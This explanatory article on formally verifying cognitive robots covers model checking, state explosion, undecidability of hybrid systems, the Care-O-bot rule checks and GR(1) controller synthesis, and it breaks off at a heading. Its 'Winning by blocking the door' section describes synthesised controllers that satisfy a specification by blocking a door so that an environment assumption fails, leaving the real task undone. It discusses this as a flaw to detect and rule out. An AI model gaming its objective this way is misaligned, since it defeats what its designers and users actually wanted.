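# Formal verification of cognitive robots: what has been proved, and why proofs scale poorly to robots that learn and work with people

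## What it takes to prove something about a robot

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model allows, or to find a case in which it fails. The method comes from digital hardware and software, which are already a kind of logic. Robots are harder to verify because they have bodies in physical surroundings that nobody has fully described, some of their software may come from training instead of written rules, and the people around them can act unpredictably.

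A cognitive robot perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do and often learns, whereas an ordinary factory robot repeats a fixed program. The definition in *Cognitive Robotics*, a technical committee page of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, also requires the robot to anticipate the effects of its own actions and the needs of the people near it, whether it is assisting a surgeon or stacking shelves in a busy supermarket. Sciutti (2023), in *The Present and the Future of Cognitive Robotics*, adds that such robots modify their own behaviour to become more effective. This makes proofs difficult, because the robot may behave differently a few months after an engineer has verified it.

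Most of these robots run a loop of sensing, planning and acting, which *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes as the field's central architecture. In practice the loop usually has four layers. Perception turns camera images, laser scans or sonar echoes into statements such as "person, two metres ahead". A decision layer picks the next task. Planning works out a route or a sequence of movements, and motion control turns that into motor commands many times a second. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of verification researchers and roboticists, describes an underwater vehicle of this kind that follows pipes and cables. Neural networks label its sonar images, while a behaviour tree (a branching diagram of tasks and fallbacks) manages the plan. Across the field, the report finds learned components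 mainly in perception and decision-making. Motion control more often uses equations, though some controllers are learned, and some recent robots use one large network for several layers.

In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation are too weak on their own for machines that make complicated decisions where a mistake can hurt someone. Maler (2014) gives the reason in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Each simulation covers one starting point and one sequence of disturbances, but a machine in the physical world has uncountably many possible starting points and sequences.

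### Two offices and a meeting room

A proof about a robot consists of a model, a specification, and an argument that covers every case. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for robots that learn, uses a robot in an office building as an example. We can simplify the building to two offices, a meeting room between them, and a corridor that provides a longer route. The robot travels back and forth between the offices and must never enter the meeting room while people are using it.

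The model has to record three things at each moment: where the robot is (office 1, office 2, meeting room or corridor), which office it is heading for, and whether the meeting room is busy or free. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The model also needs transitions, the steps that can lead from one state to the next. Suppose the robot's program makes it read an occupancy sensor when it is in an office, then cut through the meeting room if the room is free or take the corridor if it is busy. From either place, the robot continues to the office it was heading for and turns round there. People come and go at any time, so the meeting room can switch between busy and free at any step. Computer scientists call such a model a transition system and label each state with the simple true-or-false statements that hold in it, here "busy", "meeting" (the robot is in the meeting room), "office1" and "office2".

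For the specification the usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). The operator □ means "always, from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", ○ means "at the next step", and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen eventually. The rule about the meeting room becomes:

□(busy → ¬meeting)

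The formula □(busy → ¬meeting) means that at every moment, if the room is busy, the robot is not in it. Without the brackets, □busy → ¬meeting means only that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts in an office and enters a meeting five steps later would satisfy the second formula.

The program above breaks the rule in one step, even though the sensor reading is correct. At step 0 the robot is in office 1 and the meeting room is free. At step 1 the robot is in the meeting room and the room is busy, because people walked in while the robot was on its way. A search through the whole model from the step 0 state reaches twelve of the sixteen states, and in two of those twelve the robot and the people share the room. In the four unreachable states, the robot is already in an office but still heading for it.

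There are at least three ways to turn this failure into a proof. An engineer could change the program so that the robot always takes the corridor; the search then reaches eight states, and none of them breaks the rule. Or she could change the model by assuming a door lock that keeps people out while the robot passes through. Now the search reaches ten states, again all good, but the result holds only as long as the lock works. Or she could change the rule. "Never enter an occupied room" might mean only that a robot outside a busy room stays outside at the next step:

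□((busy ∧ ¬meeting) → ○¬meeting)

The original program satisfies this version without repair, since it never sets off towards a room that is busy at that moment. All three proofs are correct, but only the corridor proof shows, without relying on a lock, that the robot won't interrupt a meeting.

A safety property is a rule about what must never happen, and a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies most such rules. Specifications therefore usually include liveness properties as well, which require that something good eventually happens. For the office robot, □◇office1 ∧ □◇office2 requires it to visit each office again and again, forever. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a self-driving car that wants to join a motorway. The safest thing the car can do is wait until there are no other vehicles nearby,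 which is impractical on a busy road.

### Three kinds of argument

Model checking automates what the office example did by hand. The program translates the specification into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a run state by state and tracks the information needed to check the rule. It then explores the model's possible runs together with the automaton, and either confirms that every run satisfies the rule or produces a counterexample, a run that breaks it. Once the model and the rule exist, nobody has to devise a proof by hand, and engineers can use a counterexample to see where to look for the problem. However, the basic method needs a finite model, or a finite abstraction of an infinite one.

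Theorem proving works from axioms and rules of inference, and a computer checks each step. The typical argument rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the system can make false. For the robot that keeps to the corridor, the invariant can be "the robot is not in the meeting room", which is true at the start and stays true because no instruction in the program leads into the room. The rule follows from the invariant without anyone having to list the states, so the argument works just as well for a building with three thousand offices. The hard part is finding the invariant, which can take an expert a long time for a real controller. The work that Luckcuck and colleagues list includes proofs of this kind about control algorithms for surgical robots and about the navigation of ground vehicles.

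Reachability analysis asks which states a system can get into, and it is most useful when the robot moves continuously instead of jumping from room to room. Maler describes it as simulation with sets. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in the first 10 centimetres of the corridor and its speed stays between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. After one second it must be between 0.4 and 0.7 metres along, and after five seconds between 2.0 and 3.1. If there is a glass door at 3.2 metres, this proves that the robot cannot hit it within five seconds, wherever it starts in that range and however its speed varies within the limits. The algorithm takes the current set of states, computes everything reachable from it in a short time step, adds the result to the set of states reached so far, and repeats until it reaches a time limit. Without a time limit, it can stop only when a step adds nothing new, which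 may never happen.

### How quickly the states multiply

Sixteen states can be written out by hand, but each extra yes/no variable doubles the number. Ten such variables give 1,024 states, and twenty give about a million. A model that records whether each of thirty rooms is busy or free has 1,073,741,824 possible occupancy patterns, without counting the robot's position. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this exponential growth the state explosion problem.

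Components that run side by side also multiply the number of states. In Tripakis's lecture notes *Formal System Modeling* (2019), ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states of each process raises that to about ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 10^20. Even three 32-bit integers in one program allow 2^96 combinations, more than 10^28. The growth with the number of processes makes robots harder to verify, because their software typically consists of many processes exchanging messages.

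Model checkers can handle some very large state counts, though, by storing sets of states as compact formulas, treating symmetrical states as one, and dropping variables that don't affect the rule. Researchers have used such methods to check systems with 10^120 reachable states. Tripakis still ranks state explosion as the number one problem in formal verification, while conceding that things are much better than they were forty years ago. The methods work best on models with a regular structure, such as digital circuits, and a robot's physical motion is less regular. If each quantity is divided into 100 steps, a wheeled robot with two coordinates, a heading and a speed has 100 million possible states. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10^28.

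### Why no tool can always answer

A robot mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. The standard model for this is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes (driving, docking, waiting), equations of motion for each mode, and conditions for jumping between modes. Whether a hybrid automaton can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general.

No program can determine, for every hybrid automaton and every unsafe state, whether the automaton can reach that state, however fast the computer. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that even a small addition to timed automata can make this question undecidable. Timed automata are finite machines with clocks, and the question is decidable for them. But adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, lets an automaton imitate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer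 that can carry out any computation. A program that settled reachability for such automata could therefore also determine whether any given computer program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety is impossible for this class of models. This is true of the class as a whole, but engineers regularly produce proofs about particular robots. Henzinger and colleagues also found a sizeable class of models for which an algorithm can always produce an answer. The conditions for belonging to it are severe, and one is that a variable's value must be reset whenever the variable starts to change at a different rate. A robot's position doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that slows down continues from where it is.

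Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is sure to contain the exact reachable set, and usually only up to a time limit. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the robot in the model cannot reach one within the time covered. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because that state may lie in the part that the approximation added. These methods can thus prove that a model is safe but not that it is unsafe (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017, *Divide and Conquer*).

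How much the approximation adds depends on the shapes the tool computes with. Upright boxes take the least computation but often add the most. If a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If that box is then turned and boxed in the same way, and so on for eight turns in total, the original square is back where it began, but the final box has 256 times its area. Manganaris and colleagues report that this growth, called the wrapping effect, was a problem in early attempts to verify robots controlled by neural networks, where errors in the network's output and errors in the motion increased each other. Better-fitting shapes take more time and memory. Schupp and colleagues mention the compromise of starting with boxes and switching to a more precise shape only along the paths that look dangerous.

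### From exhaustive to realistic

Proof is one of several ways to gain confidence in a robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the techniques into four families, in decreasing order of exhaustiveness:

| Family | What it does | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Generates a controller from the specification | Every case of a coarse model |
| Design-time verification | Proves or refutes a property of an existing design | Every case of a more detailed model |
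| Runtime monitoring | Checks the specification while the robot runs | The run now in progress |
| Testing | Tries the robot, or a simulation of it, in chosen scenarios | The scenarios tried |

Methods that cover more cases represent the robot and its surroundings less realistically. Synthesis takes the most computation because it has to find a controller as well as cover every case, so it needs the coarsest model. Testing can use the complete robot with its real sensors and floors, but it gives no guarantee about situations nobody tried. In the office, synthesis could have produced the corridor route directly, and model checking would have found the one-step failure in the original program. A monitor would have raised the alarm when people walked in on the robot. A month of tests might never have hit the moment when the program fails, though falsification, a form of testing that actively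 searches for violations, would have had a better chance.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single family is enough. Their ordering also helps explain why Manganaris and colleagues see a continuing trade-off, in research on robots that learn, between the strength of a guarantee and the range of systems it covers. Discrete models support the richest specifications but have fallen out of favour because they grow too fast. Reachability analysis can handle a wider range of systems, but only with simpler specifications.

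### What to ask of any proof

One measure of a proof is how many states it covers or, for continuous systems, how many dimensions, and the record on dimensions is modest. Manganaris and colleagues find that methods that pass sets of states through a neural network and a motion model have succeeded mostly on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many of the tools accept only fairly shallow networks of a simple type, while the most capable robots now run on transformers and diffusion models, which are much larger designs from language and image generation. Researchers have begun working on verifying these larger models, but they are a long way from verifying a whole robot.

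A proof about a small model may be easy to get but worth little if the model doesn't match the robot and its surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists the difficulty of modelling an open, changing and only partly visible environment first among its problems for verification. It places the reality gap, the difference between how the model behaves and how the physical robot and its surroundings behave, close behind. One of the report's cases is a robot arm for catching space debris, with twenty formal requirements checked both by proof and by runtime monitors. Some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical testbed, although the proof about the model was still correct.

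A proof covers only the formula that somebody wrote down, so it also matters who wrote the specification and what they left out. Specifying "avoid collisions with pedestrians" requires defining a pedestrian for a camera. The workshop's participants give the example of a car that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that someone is crossing the road. Their other example, being polite and letting people pass when culturally appropriate, is even harder to specify. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright while helping as little as possible, since too much help defeats the therapy. There is no agreed formula for how much help is too much.

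Strictly speaking, a proof lapses when the system changes, unless it covered the change in advance. A software update, a retrained network or a move to a new building can each break an assumption, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for methods that recheck only the affected parts instead of starting again. Operators' behavior can also change. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that operators grow less cautious as they get used to a machine, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. A model of the staff from the robot's first week may therefore be wrong by the end of the year, even if the robot itself hasn't changed.

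## A household robot whose rules were checked exhaustively

The Care-O-bot is a mobile "robot butler" from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, with a tray, a synthesised voice and an arm that ends in a three-fingered gripper. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in its Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield. More than 50 sensors in the house detect things such as whether the fridge door is open, the television is on or someone is sitting on the sofa. The robot chooses what to do using 31 if-then rules in a database. Because people wrote these rules and its decision-making involves no neural network, it should be among the cognitive robots best suited to exhaustive checking.

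In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) used a model checker on all 31 of the robot's rules. They then repeated the check with increasingly realistic models of the person in the house, without changing the rules.

### From a rule database to a model

One of the rules is for lowering the tray. If the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow to show that it is moving, lowers the tray, waits about a second, turns the light white and waits again. It then sets "tray raised" to false and "tray lowered" to true in the database.

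The researchers rewrote each rule in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, which NASA had used for teams of astronauts and robots. Brahms has a construct for "when these conditions hold, do this", so most rules needed only one such construct. Rules for asking the person a question on a tablet sometimes needed two or more. An existing program then translated the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, a model checker publicly available since 1991 that engineers have used on flood barriers, telephone switches and space missions.

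The translation leaves out the physical side of the rule. In the Brahms model, "lower the tray" is an activity that takes some time, after which the tray is always recorded as lowered, so the tray can't jam halfway. The proof also assumes that the separate software for navigation and obstacle avoidance works, that every sensor reading is correct, and that only one person lives in the house.

### Sending the robot to the kitchen

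The team checked four properties:

- If the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person tells it to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together.
- If it is 5 pm, the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

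Slightly simplified, the first of these is:

□(B told_kitchen → ◇ B in_kitchen)

Here B means that the robot has the statement on record. Brahms calls such a record a belief.

Suppose the simulated person taps "go to the kitchen" on the tablet. The request goes into the robot's records, which makes the left-hand side of the formula true. It also satisfies the condition of a rule that moves the robot and records its new location, which makes the right-hand side true. SPIN searched every run the model allows for one in which the request arrives and the robot never afterwards records being in the kitchen, and found none.

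*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that this search covered 652,573 states and took 20.7 seconds on a laptop. The television property took longest to check, at 30.7 seconds, because its formula translates into a slightly more complex automaton.

The formula is weaker than it looks because it only relates one of the robot's records to another. A robot that stopped in the hall but mistakenly recorded "kitchen" would satisfy it. The medicine property is even weaker. The team derived it from the requirement that the robot remind the person to take their medicine at the right time, but it only requires the robot to register that the medicine is due. A robot that registered this at eight in the evening and told no one would still satisfy it.

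### What it costs to model a person

In the first model, the person has six options at any point: go to the kitchen, go to the living room, watch television, send the robot to one room or the other, or do nothing. When the robot offers to watch television together, the person always accepts. Brahms attaches a probability to each choice, but SPIN explores every outcome, likely or unlikely. (Model checkers that calculate with the probabilities appear later, in the case of the robot that hands over a table leg.)

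Real people do more than this, so the first refinement replayed a log of what people had done during experiments in the Robot House. The log covers four days and 11 hours, but the longest fragment the team could check was 21 hours, about a fifth of the total. The software had reached a limit on names. State explosion wasn't the cause, because a replayed log adds no branches to the search.

A replayed log also has only one order of activities, and the same person may do them in a different order the next day. The second refinement therefore let the person choose freely among the 26 activities in the log. The third let activities overlap, since people can eat and watch television at the same time.

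| Model of the person | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six possible actions | 302,160 | about 10 seconds |
| 26 activities, freely chosen | 1.12 million | about 105 seconds |
| Overlapping activities | about 4.4 million | about 860 seconds |

All four properties held each time. Because of the person alone, the number of states grew 15-fold and the time 86-fold from the first row to the last, so each state took about six times as long to process. The last check needed nearly 6 gigabytes of memory.

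These numbers are manageable, but they are for someone who lives alone. If two people each choose among 26 activities, there are 676 possible combinations at any moment, even without overlaps, and a visiting carer would multiply that again.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues raise the problem that people change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. Free choice does handle this problem well. Someone who finds the robot's television invitations tiresome might start sitting in the kitchen, and the second and third refinements already cover that change because they allow the activities in any order. They don't cover an activity that never appeared in the log.

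### What happens when the doorbell rings

In the 2014 model, the doorbell never rang and the person was the only source of unexpected events, so only one of the robot's behaviours could be triggered at a time. In the real house, several rules often apply at once, and the robot picks the one with the highest priority, on a scale from 0 to 90. Some behaviours always finish once they start, while others stop if a higher-priority one is triggered. The 2014 model included neither priorities nor interruptions.

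Later that year, Dixon, Webster and colleagues added both in *The fridge door is open*. They translated the same 31 behaviours by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. They let the doorbell, fridge door, television and other sensors switch on or off at any moment, rather than modelling a person.

NuSMV took 7.7 seconds to show that the kitchen property is false. Going to the kitchen has priority 40 and is interruptible. Higher-priority tasks, such as checking the doorbell (80), announcing an open fridge door (60) and giving the medicine reminder (50), can stop the robot on the way, so the property fails even when the robot has already selected the trip. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the four properties from the earlier study.

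It isn't clear how much this should worry a resident. "Eventually" allows any finite delay, so a robot that answers the door before going to the kitchen satisfies the property. The property fails only if the robot never arrives, which can happen in two ways. The doorbell might ring every time the robot turns towards the kitchen, forever, which the model permits but no household will experience. Or an interruption might make the robot drop the request, which would be a real defect. The researchers attribute the failures to higher-priority behaviours and interruptions, which could mean either case. Adding an assumption that the interruptions stop at some point would distinguish the two.

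Three of the seven properties in this second study were true. Once selected, an announcement about the fridge door always finishes. A command to raise the tray always ends with the tray up. An open fridge door interrupts a trip to the kitchen, as the designers intended, unless the robot is moving its tray at the time.

The new model had 130,593 reachable states, a fifth of the earlier number, although it covered far more things that could go wrong. Part of the reduction came from dropping delays of a minute or less and counting longer ones in steps of 15 minutes. The rest came from avoiding Brahms, whose translation included many features that the rules never used. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much a proof covers.

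### Checking again after the rules change

The rule database kept changing as researchers at Hertfordshire studied new functions, and each change put the earlier proofs out of date. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, Gainer's undergraduate dissertation at Liverpool, describes CRutoN, a program that automatically translates a set of rules into input for NuSMV. The main difficulty was interpreting the rules, which had no fixed syntax or formal definition, and Gainer had to write to Hertfordshire to clear up parts of the robot's behaviour. CRutoN's users can describe new forms of rule, clarify ambiguous rules when prompted, and choose how finely to represent time, which helps limit the number of states.

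Gainer, Dixon and colleagues published the tool in *CRutoN* (2017). It makes repeated checks much less work, but somebody still has to understand the robot first. Dixon recalls in *Verifying Autonomous Robots* (2020) that understanding how the robot executes its rules took a lot of close work with the Hertfordshire team.

Residents and carers may want to add rules too, but they can't be expected to write temporal logic. According to *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021), users often have to check that a program is correct, even when the system generated it. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built a check into the Care-O-bot's teaching screen, where a user chooses what the robot should do and then when it should do it. They decided against using CRutoN and a model checker for this because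 they saw no good way to explain a counterexample to someone who isn't a programmer.

Their check compares the new rule with each existing one and takes less than a second for the whole database. Write P(a) for the set of conditions of rule a, and π(a) for its priority. Then rule a *overrides* rule b if

P(a) ⊆ P(b) and π(a) > π(b)

Rule b can never run if rule a has higher priority and all of a's conditions hold whenever b's do. Suppose the robot has a rule with priority 30 that sends it to the kitchen when the fridge door is open. A carer then adds a rule with priority 10 that, when the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa, sends the robot to the sofa to tell them. The new rule will never run, because the kitchen rule takes precedence whenever the fridge door is open.

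If the two priorities are equal, a *interferes* with b, and which one runs depends on the order in which the database returns them. This matters because the simple version of the teaching screen gives all new rules the same priority. The check also gives milder warnings when the rule with more conditions has the higher or equal priority, since the other rule is then blocked only some of the time.

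The check is fast, but it detects a conflict only if one rule's conditions include all of the other's. In Koay and colleagues' user study, one rule sent the robot to the kitchen when the kettle was on, and another sent it to the sofa when the resident sat down there. If she sits down while the kettle is boiling, both rules apply with equal priority, but neither set of conditions contains the other, so the check gives no warning. The doorbell and the trip to the kitchen conflict in the same way. The quick check would miss the kind of problem that NuSMV found, and Koay and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a partial analysis.

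The user study had 20 participants, aged 26 to 69, who played newly hired technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. Each participant did one part of the job with the check on and the other with it off. With the check on, 19 of the 20 said the system probably or definitely helped them understand how behaviours interfere, compared with 14 when it was off. Fifteen said it helped them resolve inconsistencies in the instructions with the check on, compared with 9 when it was off. People who had programmed robots before benefited no more than the others, although a real difference could easily go unnoticed in such a small group. The questionnaire recorded opinions, which are weaker evidence than a count of the conflicts people fixed.

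Even a perfect version of this check would show a carer only whether a new rule will run, not whether the robot ought to follow it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that a home robot needs a way to compare new behaviours with the regulations that apply to it, and a separate layer of principles to decide whether to carry out or ignore a request that conflicts with them. The Care-O-bot's teaching screen has neither a way to make that comparison nor a layer of principles.

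### What the proof was worth to the household

None of the four properties addresses whether the robot can hurt someone, which is probably the first thing a person sharing a house with a heavy machine would ask. All four are liveness properties, and none specifies anything the robot must never do. The most obvious dangers, such as driving into someone or spilling a hot drink, depend mainly on the motion control and sensing that the model left out.

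The work was more useful to the engineers. To build the models, the researchers had to establish exactly how the robot schedules and interrupts its behaviours, which nobody had formally defined. They also found a small bug, a wrongly set flag, by reading the rules rather than by running the model checker. All seven results in the NuSMV study matched their predictions. Dixon describes the properties as at least a sanity check and says it would be better to try properties based on what people require of the robot.

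Relying on residents to catch what the proofs missed would be risky. In another Robot House experiment, 40 people carried out tasks with a robot that either worked properly or appeared faulty. The faults seemed to lower their opinion of its reliability, but not their willingness to follow its instructions. Their willingness depended more on the task, particularly on whether the task's effects could be undone. Nobody lives in the Robot House permanently, so there is no record of how a resident would treat the robot after months of small mistakes.

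The medicine reminder would have been a good first thing to check, because a household would want to know that the robot gives it within, say, ten minutes of 5 pm, even if someone is at the door or the fridge is open. Under the priorities in the database, both the doorbell and the fridge door can interrupt the reminder. The models also represented time too coarsely to check a ten-minute deadline, although Dixon suggests that a different model checker could handle timing better.

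## A controller generated from its specification

People wrote the Care-O-bot's 31 rules, and researchers then checked them for mistakes. In correct-by-design synthesis, by contrast, an engineer writes only the specification, and a program either generates a controller that meets it in every case the model allows or reports that no such controller exists. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, asks why anyone would still verify programs if a computer can generate correct ones. One reason is that synthesis can take a lot of computation, and another is that a generated controller can satisfy its specification in ways nobody wanted.

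*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) applied the method to mobile robots. Its running example is a robot that searches a floor of 12 regions for someone called Nemo. The robot's instructions, in English, are to look in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, to stay put and switch on a video camera if it finds him, and to switch the camera off and resume the search if he disappears.

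### Assumptions and guarantees

The specification has the form

φₑ → φₛ

where φₑ lists what the engineer assumes about the environment and φₛ lists what the robot guarantees in return. (Contracts between components, which the planetary rover case explains, have the same form.) Each side says how things start, which steps are possible, and what must happen again and again:

| | Environment (assumed) | Robot (guaranteed) |
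|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nemo is out of sight | It is in region 1, 2 or 3 with the camera off |
| At every step | Outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, the Nemo sensor's reading doesn't change | It stays or moves to a neighbouring region; if it sees Nemo, it stays with the camera on; otherwise the camera is off |
| Again and again | Nothing | For each of regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, it is there or it sees Nemo |

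In logic, the last entry for the robot is

□◇(r1 ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r3 ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r5 ∨ nemo) ∧ □◇(r8 ∨ nemo)

where ∨ means "or", r1 means that the robot is in region 1, and nemo means that its sensor detects Nemo.

Specifications of this form belong to a class called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2005) introduced in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. GR(1) cannot express some requirements, such as that the robot eventually settles in one place for good. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that they could still express most of the tasks they came across, though they had to reword some of them.

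### A game with six states

The synthesis program treats the task as a game in which the environment is the robot's opponent. At each step, the environment determines the sensor readings, and then the robot chooses its action. A specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does.

A smaller example than Nemo's shows how the program finds a strategy. Suppose a left room, a hall and a right room lie in a row, with a door between the hall and the right room. The robot must visit both rooms again and again. At each step, the environment opens or closes the door. The robot then stays put or moves to a neighbouring region, but it can go through the door only if the door is open. Three robot positions and two door settings make six states.

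The program works backwards from the goal. For the right room, it starts with the two states in which the robot is already there. It then adds every state from which the robot can respond to whatever the environment does next with a move into the set collected so far. In this case it adds none, because a robot in the hall needs an open door and the environment can keep the door closed. A robot that starts in the left room or the hall therefore has no winning strategy, and the specification is unrealizable.

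We can repair it by assuming that the door is open again and again, □◇open. A run in which the door stays closed for ever now counts as a win for the robot, because φₑ → φₛ is true whenever φₑ is false. The calculation for the right room becomes:

| Round | States added | What the robot does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right room, door open or closed | It has arrived |
| 1 | Hall, door open or closed | It goes through if the door is open, and otherwise waits |
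| 2 | Left room, door open or closed | It moves to the hall |

All six states are now winning. The calculation for the left room is much the same, except that the robot may have to wait in the right room until it can get out. An outer loop then removes any state from which the robot could reach one room but not then the other, and repeats both calculations until nothing changes. In this game, it removes no states. The table gives the controller its rules. The robot moves to a state from an earlier round or waits for the door, and when it reaches its goal, it switches to the other one.

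For the Nemo search, the program produces an automaton that tours the four regions with the camera off and stops wherever it finds Nemo. A separate motion controller carries out each step, driving the robot from any point in one region into the next without crossing a third. The guarantee holds for the physical robot only if these controllers work, the map is right and the sensors are never wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume all three. The model may also delay a change of action until the robot enters a new region, so the camera can stay on for a while after Nemo has gone.

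### What it costs to generate a controller

For full linear temporal logic, the time synthesis takes can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli credits this result to Roni Rosner in 1989. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same input, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. The value of 2^(2^n) is about four billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10. Although this bound describes only the worst case, it discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

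GR(1) made the method practical again. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in a longer paper also called *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, show that the number of operations grows with the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of recurring assumptions and the number of recurring guarantees. Each operation acts on a whole set of states and can itself be slow.

The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of propositions, though good modelling can keep it down. The Nemo search has 14 propositions, which have 16,384 true-false combinations, but the rules allow only 16 of them. In a larger example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot uses a bone, a piece of yarn and a flute to herd dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. Using one proposition per region would require 41 propositions in total, with about two trillion combinations. They numbered the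 regions in binary instead, so the robot's position needs only six propositions and the total falls to 12, with 4,096 combinations.

In 2009 an ordinary desktop computer took a few seconds to generate an automaton with a few hundred states and about an hour to generate one with 50,000. Bloem and colleagues tested their method on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Generating the circuit took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The generated circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than the one Bloem's group had designed by hand.

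Engineers have since run synthesised task plans on an Atlas humanoid. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) flew a quadcopter with synthesised controllers. In both cases synthesis produced only the top layer, which chooses among existing skills such as planning or following a path. Balance and motor control were not synthesised.

In 2012, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray proposed handling larger problems by planning only a short way ahead. In the building with thirty rooms and a billion occupancy patterns, a plan that covers only the robot's own room and the next three has to deal with 16 patterns. A sensible short plan can lead into a dead end, so the engineer must also show that each plan brings the robot closer to the goal and ends in a state from which the next plan can begin.

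### Rules that no controller can follow

The herding robot's original rules included these three:

- It must not herd a dog and a cat at the same time.
- Any dog it senses must be herded from then on, except while the robot is busy with a cat.
- Any cat it senses must be herded from then on, except while the robot is busy with a mouse.

The rules conflict when a dog and a cat appear together, because the robot must herd both but is also forbidden to do so. The program therefore generated no controller until Kress-Gazit and colleagues added an exception to the cat rule for when the robot senses a dog. A programmer coding the rules by hand could easily have missed the conflict, and the robot's behavior would then have depended on the order of the code.

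Some specifications are consistent but unrealizable. For example, a rule might require the camera to come on one step before Nemo appears. Some runs satisfy this rule, but a controller would have to know in advance when Nemo will appear to produce them reliably. Pnueli notes that researchers around 1981 overlooked this distinction. They generated programs from any specification that some run could satisfy, and those programs worked only if the environment behaved favorably.

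When a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. In the door game, the counterstrategy is to keep the door closed, which reveals the missing assumption. Counterstrategies can be much harder to read when a specification has dozens of rules. Tools can help by extracting a small set of conflicting rules, or by looking for the weakest extra assumption that would make the specification realizable. Such an assumption needs care, because assuming that the door will open doesn't ensure that anyone will open it.

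### Winning by blocking the door

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep returning to every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this requirement by standing next to a door forever so that the door can't open. The assumption about the doors is then false, so the robot no longer has to clean anything.

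The same thing can happen in the door game. Suppose the door can't open while the robot is in the hall, because it would hit the robot. Waiting in the hall still wins, but only because the robot's presence keeps the door closed. If the robot waits in the left room instead, the environment can open the door while the robot is there and close it as soon as the robot reaches the hall, which satisfies the assumption and keeps the robot out of the right room. Against an environment that does this, every winning strategy ends with the robot staying in the hall.

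We could add the assumption that nobody closes the door while the robot is in the hall. The robot could then satisfy the formula as intended, by waiting in the left room until the door opens and then going through. But the blocking strategy would still satisfy it, and nothing in the formula makes the program choose the intended strategy.

Conner and colleagues built a test for this problem into their software. It removes all of the robot's rules and gives it an impossible goal. If the robot can still win, it can only do so by making the environment break an assumption. The door game fails this test, but the Nemo search passes because it doesn't assume that anything must happen repeatedly, and the robot can never leave the environment without a legal move.

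Conner and colleagues also check the finished controller, because a realizable specification can produce one that gets stuck. They compared ways to specify actions that may fail and need retrying. Their examples were a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated logistics robot and the quadcopter. Under one formulation, the synthesis program could report success but generate a controller that entered a loop from which it could never reach its goal. Their software now searches each controller for such loops and does not install any controller that has one.

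Other researchers have changed the synthesis algorithm so that the robot must always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions made about it. This rules out blocking, but it doesn't help if the environment violates an assumption on its own.

### Nemo turns up in region 9

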